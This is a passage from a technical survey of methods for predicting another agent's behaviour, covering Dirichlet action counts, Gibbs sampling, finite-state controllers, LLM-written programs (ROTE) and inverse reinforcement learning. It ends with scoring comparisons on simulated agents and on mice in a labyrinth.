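where k is the number of actions. With α = 1, the observer starts out treating every possible set of probabilities as equally likely. Suppose there are three actions, and the demonstrator has taken them 8, 2 and 0 times. The predictions are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or about 69, 23 and 8 per cent.

The raw frequencies would give the third action zero probability, and the log loss would be infinite if the demonstrator ever took it. With α = 1, the loss for that action would be ln 13, or 2.56. A larger α makes the predicted probabilities more even, so α = 10 would give 45, 30 and 25 per cent. In a state with no visits, the prediction is one third for each action whatever α is, as in the no-information model. The formula does not assume optimality, so it fits Ben, who flips a coin before every step, as easily as it fits an expert.

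Often the observer sees where the demonstrator went but not what it did. Suppose the demonstrator is on the ring, and a step in either direction fails one time in ten and leaves it where it was. The observer starts by guessing an action for every step and then revises the guesses one at a time. Say the demonstrator has been at East eleven times, and the current guesses for ten of those visits are 8 clockwise, 2 anticlockwise and 0 staying. On the other visit, it was still at East one step later. The weight of each action is the number above the line in the formula times the probability that the action would produce what the observer saw:

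- clockwise: 9 × 0.1 = 0.9
- anticlockwise: 3 × 0.1 = 0.3
- staying: 1 × 1 = 1

These weights correspond to probabilities of 41, 14 and 45 per cent. Staying would certainly have left the demonstrator at East, but a failed clockwise step is almost as likely, because the demonstrator usually goes clockwise from there. The observer draws one of the three actions with these probabilities, replaces the old guess with it and moves on to the next step. This procedure is called *Gibbs sampling*. After many passes through the record, the successive sets of guesses show how plausible each policy is.

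The observer must know the transition model for this to work. Šošić and colleagues point out that if the observer could also revise this model, it could explain any movement by changing the dynamics instead of the policy. The model can be slightly wrong, however, because the method uses it only to infer one action from one step, so errors don't build up as they do over a long plan. The observer can also list more actions than the demonstrator has and infer from the data which ones the demonstrator uses.

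### Grouping states under shared rules

When positions are continuous, the demonstrator practically never returns to exactly the same one, so a separate set of action probabilities for each state is useless. Šošić and colleagues therefore group the states and give each group a single set of action probabilities, called a *local controller*. They pool the counts from all states in a group.

Let A be the state with counts of 8, 2 and 0, and B another state with counts of 3, 1 and 0. B's counts alone give predictions of 57, 29 and 14 per cent. If A and B share a controller, their pooled counts are 11, 3 and 0, and the predictions are 71, 24 and 6 per cent.

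Pooling helps only if the demonstrator follows the same rule in both states. The observer can check this by comparing how probable all fourteen actions are under one shared controller and under two separate ones, averaging over every set of probabilities that the prior allows. The actions are 4.1 times as probable under the shared controller as under separate ones. If B's counts had been 0, 1 and 3, they would have been only one-fortieth as probable under the shared controller.

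Besides reducing overfitting, the grouping can show which differences between situations matter to the demonstrator. An agent with limited senses can't have a separate rule for every point on a plane. Šošić and colleagues want to infer what information the demonstrator uses and how it uses it.

The number of groups is usually unknown. An ordinary Chinese restaurant process would allow any number, but it doesn't use the states' locations. It would have to group states by their action counts alone, which doesn't work if two controllers have actions in common or each state has only one observation. Šošić and colleagues instead use the *distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process*, which links nearby states and which they later reused for subgoals. Here, connected states share a controller, so the links determine the number of groups.

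The sampling algorithm removes one link at a time and draws a new one. If the new link would join two groups, the algorithm multiplies its weight by the ratio that measures how well the groups' actions fit together, such as the 4.1 above. Suppose B is half a unit from A, A links to itself, and there are no other states. With the distance function that Šošić and colleagues use for the circling agent, a link from B to A has a weight of 0.78 before the actions are taken into account. A link from B to itself has a weight of about 0.024, the average value they inferred in that experiment. With counts of 3, 1 and 0, B joins A with a probability of 99 per cent. With counts of 0, 1 and 3, the probability is still 45 per cent, although the actions favour separate groups by 40 to 1. The prior can therefore keep neighbouring states in one group despite quite strong evidence, and the model needs a lot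 of data to find a sharp boundary.

Šošić and colleagues tried this on ten simulated journeys of the circling agent, each 100 steps long, and repeated the experiment 100 times. A model that had the right number of controllers but ignored distance did only slightly better than an untrained one. Another model took distance into account through a single parameter that sets how strongly neighbours tend to share a controller. They chose its value by minimising the prediction error, which they calculated using the agent's true policy, information a real observer wouldn't have. The distance-dependent process still predicted best, even though it also had to infer the number of controllers. Its distribution over that number peaked at the correct value, eight.

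The test favours the method, since the simulated agent actually follows one rule per region. The errors were largest at the boundaries between regions, as the example of A and B suggests.

Šošić and colleagues predict actions in new states by freezing the model and giving each new state the controller of the nearest recorded state. They freeze the model because adding unvisited states would change its conclusions about the visited ones. Copying the nearest controller is reasonable close to the recorded states but can fail badly further away. If all the circling agent's recorded journeys stayed inside the radius at which it reverses direction, the model would confidently predict the wrong direction outside that radius.

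Šošić and colleagues call the method a hybrid because the groups reflect the structure of the task, but it is subintentional by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition. The observer can learn something about the demonstrator from the groups, but not what the demonstrator wants. The observer may not even be able to learn what the demonstrator perceives, because an agent that sees its exact position but responds in the same way throughout a region would produce the same groups.

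### A patroller in a corridor

All the policies so far depend only on the current state, but some behaviour can't be predicted without memory. For example, a patroller walks back and forth between the ends of a five-cell corridor, so a round trip takes eight steps. A table of actions by position soon predicts the two steps that start from the end cells. The other six start from the three inner cells, each of which the patroller crosses once in each direction. The best memoryless policy gives each direction a probability of 1/2 there, so its average log loss per step is 0.75 × ln 2, or about 0.52. Neither more data nor any grouping of the cells will reduce this loss.

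A *finite-state controller* with two nodes predicts every move. The patroller goes right in the first node and left in the second. The controller switches to the second node when the patroller reaches the right-hand end, and back to the first when it reaches the left-hand end. Each node holds action probabilities, so the controller needs no planner. The reward machine for a guard in a corridor also had two nodes, but they held rewards, which a planner had to turn into actions.

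The observer could also add the previous action to the table, as with Ann on the ring. This works as long as the fitted rule uses both the position and the previous action. A clone that learned only to repeat the previous action would be right on six steps out of eight, but it would miss every turn. Jha and colleagues say that neural models of behaviour often fail in this way, by not capturing what causes an action.

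Adding past actions becomes impractical when the relevant event is further back. Suppose the patroller tries a door at the left-hand end on every second visit. Each time the patroller arrives there, the observer has to know whether it tried the door on the previous visit, which would be nine actions ago. A table that goes back nine actions would have an enormous number of entries, most of them empty. A controller needs only five nodes, one for trying the door and two for each direction.

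### Learning a controller of unknown size

Controllers are difficult to infer because the observer cannot see the nodes or how many there are. *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs* (Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, 2016) infers both. It uses *probabilistic deterministic finite-state controllers*, in which each node has its own action probabilities, and the current node, the action taken and the next observation fully determine the next node. The demonstrator's current position affects its action only through the current node.

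*Interactive POMDPs with finite-state models of other agents* (Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, 2017) compares the nodes to discrete "mental states", although the model never represents a belief explicitly. In the tiger game, for example, a one-step planner who hears the growl correctly 85 per cent of the time should open a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than the other. Five nodes are enough to carry this out: the sides are level, left is ahead by one, right is ahead by one, open the left door, and open the right door. Each node corresponds to a range of beliefs about the tiger, but none contains a probability.

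Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2015), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Policies in Interactive POMDPs*, found optimal controllers of 3, 5 and 7 nodes for players who hear correctly 96, 85 and 70 per cent of the time. One would expect these sizes if the player needs to hear one, two or three more growls from one side than from the other. The player has beliefs, preferences and a plan, so a controller that predicts a demonstrator perfectly is no evidence that the demonstrator doesn't plan.

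The prior over controllers has to allow any number of nodes without encouraging unnecessary ones. A controller can be drawn with an arrow from each combination of node, action and observation to the next node. The arrows' targets follow a Chinese restaurant process. The probability that an arrow points to an existing node is proportional to the number of arrows already pointing there, and the probability that it points to a new node is proportional to α. The choice of starting node counts as the first arrow.

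With two actions and two observations, each node needs four arrows. If α is 1, the starting node's first arrow points back to that node with probability 1/2. If all the earlier arrows point back, the second, third and fourth do so with probabilities 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, so the chance of a controller with only one node is 1/5. With α = 5, that chance is less than 1 per cent. A new arrow is more likely to point to a node that many arrows already point to. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz think this is appropriate because an agent often returns to some nodes, such as one that starts the task afresh.

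The action probabilities in each node have a Dirichlet prior, so the observer can update them by counting, as before. Suppose the observer of the corridor sees which way the patroller goes and whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. With α = 1 and an imaginary count of 1 for each direction, the two-node controller that predicts every move starts out one-twelfth as probable as a one-node controller, if we ignore arrows that the patroller never uses. After one round trip the two-node controller is twice as probable as the one-node controller, and after two round trips more than 200 times as probable.

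In real problems there are far too many possible controllers to compare one by one. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz start from a controller with a single node and repeatedly make random changes to it:

1. They pick one arrow and redraw where it points. The weight of each destination is its prior weight times the probability that the changed controller gives to the demonstrator's actions. A new node needs arrows of its own, so the algorithm draws several ready-made candidates from the prior.
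2. Every fiftieth round, they propose splitting a node in two or merging two nodes, and accept or reject the proposal by a rule that favours more probable controllers. Without this step the algorithm can get stuck, because a second node may be useful only once several arrows have changed.
3. If the observer saw the demonstrator imperfectly, they redraw the hidden states, observations and actions so that they agree with the current controller and with what the observer did see.
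4. They redraw α and the strength of the prior on actions.

The experiments ran 5,000 rounds, discarded the first half and kept every hundredth controller after that. The variety among the resulting 25 controllers reflects how uncertain the observer still is.

A planning agent can then use the collection of controllers to choose its own actions. In this version of the interactive POMDP, the planner has beliefs about which controller the other agent has and which node that controller is in. If the other agent is also modelling the planner, an intentional model of it would have to include a model of the planner, which would include a model of the other agent, and so on. Controllers avoid this regress, so the problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP with a larger set of states. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz solve it approximately by simulating many possible futures and concentrating on the promising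 ones.

### How well the controllers worked

The 2016 paper has three test problems. In the tiger game, the other agent's true controller has 5 nodes. In a three-by-four maze, the planning agent chases the other agent, which gets a reward of 20 for reaching a corner. The other agent usually doesn't know where it is, and its controller has 42 nodes. In the third, on a five-by-five grid, the other agent uses a 36-node controller and tries to reach a safe house before the planning agent intercepts it.

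Panella and Gmytrasiewicz first let the observer see all of the other agent's actions and observations. They measured how much the action probabilities of the learned and true controllers differed, giving more weight to the nodes that the agents used most. In the tiger game, the difference was close to zero after 64 steps, and the learned controllers settled at the correct five nodes. The other two problems took much longer. On the grid, the number of nodes approached 36. In the maze, it stayed below 42 even when the behaviour was almost identical, because the agent spent less than 1 per cent of its time in more than half of its nodes.

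The maze result shows that, when data are scarce, this kind of model learns the common routines but leaves out the nodes for rare situations. Its average score can therefore be excellent even though its predictions are wrong whenever something unusual happens. That average is little reassurance to an observer who cares mainly about the unusual moments, such as someone looking for faults.

In the second experiment, the planning agent saw the other agent only indirectly or with errors. In the maze, for example, it saw the other agent's position correctly 80 per cent of the time. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz compared the learned controllers with two simple models, one that gave all actions equal probability and one that used their long-run frequencies, as fictitious play does. The planning agent got more reward with the learned controllers in all three problems, and with longer records its reward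 approached what it could get if it knew the true controller. In the maze, a controller learned from 256 observations closed about 90 per cent of the gap in reward between the equal-probability model and the true controller.

Neither simple model takes the other agent's situation into account, so both are easy to outperform. The paper doesn't test an intentional model against the controllers. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) reports that its method for learning another agent's beliefs and rewards performed better than methods with subintentional models.

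In the 2016 experiments the other agent never changed its controller, but the 2017 article also considers agents that adapt. The planning agent relearns the controllers at regular intervals from a window of recent steps, starting from the controller it currently considers most probable. According to Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, learning still raised the planning agent's reward when the other agent worked out its actions as it went along instead of following a fixed controller. In one environment, two agents that were learning about each other came to coordinate.

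They also show that the planning agent can use a learned controller to find out about the world. A player who has learned how another player behaves in the tiger game could see that player open the right-hand door and conclude that the tiger is probably on the left. This inference needs only the learned connection between what the other player hears and does, so it doesn't require ascribing a belief to that player.

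The method requires the observer to know the transition model, the actions, and the probability of each observation the other agent might receive, but not that agent's goals. *Multiagent Stochastic Planning With Bayesian Policy Recognition* (Panella, 2013) describes an earlier version that could learn controllers without knowing how the other agent's observations worked or even how many there were, but the observer had to see the true state of the world and every action.

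Panella and Gmytrasiewicz recommend controllers when the other agent's preferences are unknown or its rationality is in doubt. They consider a subintentional model wasteful when the reward is known, because it ignores the reward. Finite controllers also cannot represent every behaviour. A patroller who makes one round trip before trying the door, then two before the next try, then three, and so on, has to count without limit, which no finite number of nodes can do.

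### Behaviour as a short program

Each patroller's behaviour is easy to describe in a sentence, but every arrow in a controller has to be learned from the data. Jha and colleagues use a large language model to write such descriptions as computer code, a method they call ROTE ("Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables"). They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light before crossing, and that people often use these scripts to predict each other without thinking about beliefs or goals.

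ROTE gives the language model a record of what the agent observed and did, and prompts it to write many short Python programs that would produce the same behaviour. In some versions, it first summarises the record in words. Each program has a finite set of internal states and predicts one definite action at a time. Because real agents make mistakes, ROTE assigns probability 1 − ε to the predicted action and divides ε equally among the other actions. It then weights the programs by how well they explain the record, and can replace improbable ones with new ones. Finally, it combines the predictions of the best programs according to their weights.

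Suppose the patroller has six possible actions and ε is 10 per cent, so each unpredicted action has a probability of 2 per cent. One program always moves the patroller right, and another moves it right to one wall, then left to the other, and repeats. Both programs fit the first four steps equally well. On the fifth step the patroller turns back, and the second program becomes 45 times as probable as the first. After a full round trip, it is about 4 million times as probable.

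A third program might be "four steps right, four steps left, repeat". In a corridor of five cells, it makes the same predictions as the program about walls, so the observer can't tell them apart from the record. The observer has to rely on the prior, which here comes largely from which programs the language model tends to generate. Jha and colleagues appeal to Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which shorter programs are more probable beforehand. In practice, they prompt the language model for concise code and do not directly include program length when calculating how well a program fits. They find that shorter programs tend to predict more accurately. Brevity may help, but simple behaviour would also tend to produce programs that are both short and accurate.

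Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against relying on simplicity doesn't apply to ROTE, because ROTE has to find only the policy, not the planner and reward behind it.

The main tests took place in a grid world called Construction, where agents can walk around and carry coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts for the agents and recorded 100 journeys for each. One agent patrols from left to right and back. Others follow the outer wall, trace an L shape, or snake across the grid row by row. ROTE had no access to the scripts. The researchers also asked ten people to act out the scripts without seeing the code, and tested ROTE in Partnr, a simulated household where language models control the agents.

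ROTE might predict well only because the agents' behaviour is repetitive. To check, Jha and colleagues correlated its accuracy with how often the agents revisited states and how often they repeated actions. The correlations were 0.30 and 0.06 respectively, which they call extremely low. That is a fair description of the second, but 0.30 suggests that repetition made at least some difference.

Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to follow the form of a finite-state machine. For the scripted agents, the strictest version did as well as the others. For people, the best version described the internal states explicitly but otherwise left the code open-ended. In the household setting, where agents pursue tasks without seeing everything, the strictest version did significantly worse than open-ended code. They suggest that inverse planning might suit such cases better.

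The boundary between scripts and planning is not sharp. Three of the ten scripted agents use a standard search algorithm, A*. One repeatedly looks for the shortest route to a blue block, and another patrols the corners while avoiding coloured blocks because it believes that touching them carries a penalty. A program that reproduced these agents in full would contain a goal and a planner, so it would be an intentional model written in Python. ROTE prompts the language model to assume simpler behaviour, even when the agent does plan, but Python programs can still contain planners. Jha and colleagues also argue that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, inferring a program's internal states is equivalent to inferring beliefs.

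ROTE needs much less data about the individual demonstrator than the other methods in this section because its language model has already learned from other sources which routines are common. In one test, it used only 20 steps of an agent's behaviour. The observer must see the actions and be able to put the record into words or code, but doesn't need a transition model to predict the next action.

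ROTE probably often fails because the language model never wrote the right program, and the later calculations can only choose among the programs it wrote. People were still much better than ROTE at predicting other people who were patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and Jha and colleagues think more powerful language models may be necessary. A faulty machine could be even harder to predict, because its behaviour may not resemble any familiar routine.

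Deliberate randomness is also a problem, because each program predicts a single action. On the ring, a program that always predicts "clockwise" for Ben would be right half the time. With ε at 10 per cent, its log loss would be 1.55, worse than the 1.10 from guessing uniformly among the three actions and the roughly 0.69 from a table of counts.

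## Comparing the models on recorded behaviour

An observer can fit intentional and subintentional models to the same recorded behaviour and see which kind predicts better. The answer depends partly on how the predictions are scored, because the scores researchers use can rank the same two models differently.

### How to score a prediction

Log loss is the most widely usable score because it requires only the recorded actions. The observer fits each model to part of the record and calculates its log loss on the rest, the *held-out* data. Scoring a model on the data used to fit it would favour models flexible enough to memorise the record.

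A good log loss can be well above zero if the demonstrator acts randomly. Suppose an agent has eight compass directions and picks the best one or either of its two neighbours with equal probability. An observer who knew this policy exactly would have a log loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. Guessing uniformly among all eight gives ln 8, or about 2.08. A model's score means little without these two reference points, and with a real demonstrator nobody knows the lower one.

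Log loss also doesn't measure how far off a wrong prediction is. If an agent goes north, predicting north-east is a smaller mistake than predicting south, but log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to north. In their policy-recognition paper, Šošić and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance* instead. It treats the model's probabilities as heaps of earth, one for each direction, and measures the least work needed to rearrange them into the true probabilities. Work is the amount of earth moved times the angle it travels. If the agent always goes north, a uniform guess over eight directions has a distance of 90 degrees.

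For the agent that picks among three neighbouring directions, the two scores disagree:

| Model's prediction | Log loss | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| The three directions, equally likely | 1.10 | 0° |
| The best direction 90 per cent, the other seven equally likely | 2.87 | 31° |
| All eight directions, equally likely | 2.08 | 60° |

The confident model in the middle row scores worse than guessing on log loss, because the agent often takes the neighbouring directions and the model assigns each of them a probability of little more than 1 per cent. It scores much better than guessing on the earth mover's distance, because the direction it rates as most likely is never more than 45 degrees from the one the agent takes.

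*Value loss* measures how much reward someone would lose by following the model's policy. In their 2018 paper, Šošić and colleagues define it as

‖V* − V‖ / ‖V*‖

where V* lists the value of every state under the best policy, V lists the values under the model's policy, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. On the four-position ring with a reward on North and γ = 0.9, a policy of always stepping clockwise has a value loss of 0.72. A perfect score doesn't require correct predictions, however. Both ways round from South to North are equally long, so if the demonstrator always goes clockwise from South, a model that always goes anticlockwise from there is wrong every time and has a value loss of zero.

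Log loss and value loss also ranked the methods differently in the simulated grid where Zhu and colleagues had an agent sometimes give up and go home. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL, but dynamic IRL with a well-chosen smoothness setting had a lower value loss on the goal-seeking policy (2.97 against 5.58). Dynamic IRL did badly on the giving-up policy.

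Calculating the earth mover's distance to the true policy requires knowing that policy, and calculating value loss requires knowing the true reward. Neither is known for a mouse, though both are known in a simulation.

### A circling agent on a grid

Šošić and colleagues tested both kinds of model on a version of their circling agent that moves on a 21-by-21 grid of 441 states. The agent has eight directions instead of 24, and the noise in its movement is as large as a single step. They varied the number of ten-step trajectories given to each method and repeated the experiment 100 times.

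Two of the methods, Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method and the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, were classical IRL. The other two fitted a policy without a reward. They were the distance-dependent version of policy recognition and an earlier method by the same researchers, which assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.

Neither IRL method captured the circling, and their average errors were nearly identical. The earlier policy method captured the general pattern but couldn't reproduce the agent's random choice among neighbouring directions. Policy recognition had the lowest error.

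Šošić and colleagues attribute the IRL methods' failure to their state-dependent rewards, but in their conclusion they say that when intentional methods fail, no simple planning procedure can explain the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show this, because a simple planner with a different reward would circle. Suppose the reward is higher the closer the agent's heading is to a right angle with the line from the origin, and the preferred direction reverses at a radius of 5. A planner that looked one step ahead would choose nearly the same best direction as the simulated agent. One short formula defines this reward over the whole grid, so it isn't just a copy of the policy.

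The simulated agent aimed to circle the origin but didn't plan. An agent that planned for the reward just described would have left a very similar record, and the two IRL methods would have failed on that record too. Like the ring, the result is therefore evidence against a class of rewards, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the demonstrator plans. To test that, the researchers would have needed an IRL method that could learn a restricted state-action reward.

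### Demonstrators that really plan

In their second experiment, Šošić and colleagues used the kind of demonstrator that IRL assumes. Each square of a grid had a 1 per cent chance of carrying a reward, positive or negative, and the demonstrator followed the best policy for those rewards. They also gave the IRL methods the correct discount factor.

With few trajectories, maximum-margin IRL predicted best, as one would expect when a handful of rewards determines the behaviour everywhere. A few journeys towards a rewarded square are evidence of what the demonstrator would do on squares it never visited, whereas a method that learns only a policy has to extrapolate from nearby squares. With many trajectories, the two subintentional methods predicted better than IRL, and their results varied less from run to run. This was true of policy recognition even though it had to learn from the data that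 the demonstrator wasn't choosing at random.

The scoring method probably explains part of why IRL lost even when its assumptions were true and data were plentiful. Šošić and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between the true and predicted distributions over the next square. Maximum-margin IRL can learn a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's but takes a different route wherever two routes are equally good. Those differences would not have affected a comparison by value loss.

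The third experiment kept the same kind of demonstrator, with 1,000 trajectories, but gave every method a wrong transition model. The model had 24 directions, although the demonstrator had only eight. The researchers also multiplied each transition probability by a random factor and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. With the perturbation at half strength, the factor lay between 0.41 and 2.41, and at full strength it could take almost any positive value. Policy recognition was less sensitive to these errors than the IRL methods, and its results varied much less.

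Policy recognition probably benefited here from using the transition model for only one step at a time, and the scoring may have helped too. The assumed actions no longer matched the real ones, so the researchers compared predicted next positions, which they calculated from the learned policy and the same wrong model. A method that chooses whichever assumed action best reproduces each observed step can therefore cancel some of the model's errors. This helps it predict movement, but doesn't show that it identified the demonstrator's actions correctly.

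Šošić and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned most of the settings by hand and did not try to get the best out of every method. They also point out that a fair comparison is hard, because some methods are meant to describe a system and others to control it, and these need different information. The researchers discuss Michini and How's subgoal model but don't test it. The IRL baselines were already old, dating from 2004 and 2008, so the experiments mostly compared a new method of one kind with early methods of the other.

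In 2018, Šošić and colleagues filled this gap with their own subgoal model that links nearby states so that they tend to share a target. They generated random problems with 100 states and 10 actions. An agent that took the same action twice from the same state would end up in the same place about half the time. A varying number of states carried rewards between 0 and 1. The demonstrator took the best action 90 per cent of the time and another action at random the rest of the time. The methods received only the states it visited, in trajectories of ten steps, and were scored by value loss.

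When few states carried rewards, the subgoal models did far better with little data than policy recognition or the two classical IRL methods. Michini and How's original model, which ignores distance, deteriorated badly as rewards became more common. So did a version that first inferred the subgoals and then assigned each unvisited state to the subgoal of the nearest recorded state. The new model still outperformed all the others when rewards were dense and assuming a few targets no longer suited the problem. It was as efficient as classical IRL with little data and as accurate as policy recognition with a lot.

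The subgoal model is intentional, since it predicts every action by planning towards a target. Its success suggests that classical IRL did worse in the earlier experiments because of its particular rewards and fitting methods, not because it assumed planning. But these demonstrators planned, apart from their slips, so the comparison doesn't show how a subgoal model would do against policy recognition when the demonstrator doesn't plan.

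Value loss also favoured the intentional models. It compares a model's policy with the best policy, not with what the demonstrator did, so a model scores better if it leaves out the demonstrator's mistakes. Šošić and colleagues give a related explanation for the poor results of policy recognition on small samples. That method treats randomness as part of the demonstrator's policy, whereas here the randomness came only from mistakes.

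### Learning what another player wants

The interactive POMDP literature has its own comparison, in which the demonstrator has beliefs as well as rewards. Han and Gmytrasiewicz use a two-player version of the tiger game. One player, the observer, tries to infer eight numbers that describe the other: its initial belief about the tiger, two numbers for how it thinks the tiger moves, two for how reliable it thinks the growls are, and its rewards for listening, meeting the tiger and finding the prize. The observer begins with 2,000 random candidates for the other player, with rewards anywhere between −200 and 200. A planner works out what each candidate would do. After each observation, the algorithm replaces candidates that explain it badly with slight variations on those that explain it well.

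This was tested on three players. The first waits for three growls in a row from the same side before opening the opposite door. The second hears very accurately and faces only a small penalty for opening the tiger's door, so it alternates between listening and opening a door. The third earns as much by listening as by finding the prize, so it always listens. The observer's score was the proportion of the other player's actions it predicted wrongly, averaged over ten runs of 30 or 50 steps.

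As observations accumulated, the intentional model made significantly fewer errors than two subintentional models, the no-information model and fictitious play. The no-information model's error rate stayed high throughout, and fictitious play had an error rate between the other two.

As in Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's experiments, these simple rivals are easy to beat, and a finite-state controller would have been a much better test. Han and Gmytrasiewicz draw the three players' policies as finite-state controllers, so a controller could predict each player as well as the intentional model could. It is still unknown which kind of model learns faster. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's learned controllers came close to the true policy in a tiger game after 64 steps, but their observer saw everything the other player heard and did, so their result can't be compared with Han and Gmytrasiewicz's.

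The inferred rewards are also suspiciously accurate. For the first player, the average candidate after 50 steps had rewards of −0.95 for listening, −99.23 for the tiger and 10.09 for the prize, compared with true values of −1, −100 and 10. But a player with rewards of −1.5, −150 and 15 would behave in exactly the same way, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. Both sets lie well within the observer's starting range. The observer can't tell them apart from behaviour alone, so something else in the procedure must have contributed to the match. The predictions could still be good, since they don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

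The NeurIPS version of the paper added a task with unmanned aircraft and deeper levels of reasoning about the other player's reasoning. Han and Gmytrasiewicz claim in the abstract that their method performs better than "methods that use subintentional models", which is a broader claim than a comparison with fictitious play supports. One reviewer of the submitted version found the results rather inconclusive and complained that it had no standard baselines or p-values, though Han and Gmytrasiewicz addressed most of this reviewer's concerns in their reply. Another reviewer asked why anyone would use the method on larger problems, given that these very small ones already required up to 2,000 samples and long running times. This reviewer noted that simple subintentional models predict less well but need far less data.

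### Programs against clones

ROTE's programs are a stronger subintentional alternative to intentional models than fictitious play is, because they can have memory and respond to the situation. Jha, Huang and colleagues report that ROTE predicted the behaviour of people and simulated agents better than other methods based on language models and better than behavioural cloning, by up to 50 per cent.

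ROTE's advantage over cloning is hard to interpret, because its language model already encodes many routines that a clone has to learn from the record. ROTE's advantage over the other language-model methods is better evidence that it helps to write programs and weight them by how well they fit the record, because those methods also use a language model's general knowledge.

The scripted agents in Construction also suited ROTE because they were short programs themselves. The tests with people are therefore more convincing, although the people were acting out the same scripts.

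None of this settles how programs compare with IRL. Comparing them separately on the three scripts that contain a search algorithm and on the other seven would be more informative than averaging over all ten, because it would show whether each kind of model does best on the agents that resemble it.

### Mice in a labyrinth

*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg et al., 2021) provides a less artificial test than simulated agents, which follow whatever kind of rule the researchers wrote. Mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth that has 127 nodes and branches like a tree. A mouse coming from the entrance has to choose between two passages six times before it reaches one of 64 dead ends, one of which has a water spout. Ten of the twenty mice were short of water. These mice could drink at most once every 90 seconds, so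 they had a reason to leave the spout and come back.

Rosenberg and colleagues favour a largely subintentional account of how the mice explore. They conclude that local turning rules, such as continuing forwards instead of reversing and alternating left and right turns, explain most of the search. A mouse following these rules doesn't need to remember which parts of the labyrinth it has visited.

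IRL researchers have since made the same recordings a standard benchmark. Ashwood and colleagues analysed them with dynamic IRL, in which the reward drifts smoothly. Zhu and colleagues then compared dynamic IRL with hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which models abrupt switches between intentions. They used 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, and held out 20 per cent of each set for testing.

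Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted the held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL did, both for the thirsty mice and for the others. Adding intentions considerably improved its predictions for the thirsty mice, but made little difference to dynamic IRL's predictions for those mice and no apparent difference for the others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an animal's intentions probably change in steps rather than smoothly.

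However, the hierarchical method also has less restricted rewards. As in the simulated grid, its better predictions could come from this freedom instead of from the abrupt switching. Zhu and colleagues partly address this with the Bayesian information criterion, which still favoured their method whenever it had more than one intention. A more direct test would use the model of Jha, Geadah and Pillow, which also switches abruptly but keeps the rewards on locations.

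Sheng and colleagues used a different division of the data. Following Ke and colleagues, who developed SWIRL, they cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. They divided these into five parts and tested on each part in turn after fitting the model to the other four. Their results, converted to log loss, include:

| Model | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess among four actions (calculated) | 1.39 |
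| Inverse Q-learning with one intention | 0.87 |
| SWIRL | 0.73 |
| Sheng and colleagues, three intentions | 0.65 |
| Sheng and colleagues, six intentions | 0.52 |

A log loss of 0.73 means that the model typically gave the mouse's actual choice a probability of 48 per cent, and 0.65 means 52 per cent. The best scores may not reflect true forecasting, because Sheng and colleagues' network receives the action at each step as part of its input, as it did on the robot data. On the mouse data they penalised rapid switching between intentions, which should limit how much this input improves the scores but can't rule out an effect.

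The number of intentions is also less clear than Sheng and colleagues suggest. They chose three partly because they judged that the improvement levels off at four. But the log loss keeps falling, from 0.65 with three intentions to 0.59 with four, 0.55 with five and 0.52 with six. When a transformer replaced the recurrent network, the model with three intentions had a log loss of 0.87, no better than with one intention. So the log loss depends heavily on the network that assigns the intentions, as well as on the number of intentions.

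Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues tested Rosenberg's turning rules on their held-out data. Zhu and colleagues' only baseline without IRL was a random policy, and Sheng and colleagues' baselines were all IRL methods. A broader comparison was feasible, since Zhu and colleagues included a forward model of learning as a baseline in a different experiment, where mice chose between two spouts. Rosenberg and colleagues' own fits can't be compared directly with these results because they were scored on a different selection of the data.

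The table includes one subintentional model under another name. Inverse Q-learning with a single intention and an unrestricted state-action reward reproduces how often the mice took each action at each node. Its log loss of 0.87 is therefore essentially that of a memoryless model built from action counts, evaluated on the same data split as the multi-intention model. In that comparison, the multi-intention model clearly performs better.

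But the table of counts doesn't include how the mouse arrived at the node, which Rosenberg's rules use. In the corridor example, a table of actions by position predicts the patroller's moves badly for the same reason. A model with one intention for going right and another for going left would predict almost every step, but so would the rule "keep going until you reach a wall". Similarly, a mouse that tends to keep moving forwards will head inwards through the labyrinth for some stretches and outwards for others. A model with several intentions could label these stretches "water" and "home", and beat the table of counts just by keeping track of the mouse's direction.

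The intentions have support beyond the log loss. In Sheng and colleagues' model, the switches tend to line up with visits to the water spout and the entrance. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the inferred intentions fit how thirsty the mice were. For the thirsty mice, one intention led straight to the water and another led back to the entrance. For the mice with plenty of water, the second intention appeared again, but wandering around the labyrinth replaced the first. Turning rules that are the same at every junction can't account for direct runs to one dead end out of 64. A mouse could still make such runs from habit, having learned which way to turn at each junction on the route.

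The exploration intention is harder to interpret as an aim. According to the fitted switching probabilities, an exploring mouse is more likely to switch to going home at the next step than to keep exploring, so exploration lasts less than two steps on average.

A simple way to help separate goals from momentum would be to predict each action from the mouse's current node and the one it just left. The labyrinth has 126 passages, each of which a mouse can travel in two directions, so this model needs only 252 sets of action probabilities. The 119,000 steps in Sheng and colleagues' data are enough to estimate them. If the model scored about 0.87 on the same five-part test, memory for direction would explain little of the improvement. If it scored close to 0.65, the predictions would give no reason to prefer a model with three intentions to one in which the mouse remembers where it just came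 from.

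## Predicting behaviour after the environment or the payoff changes

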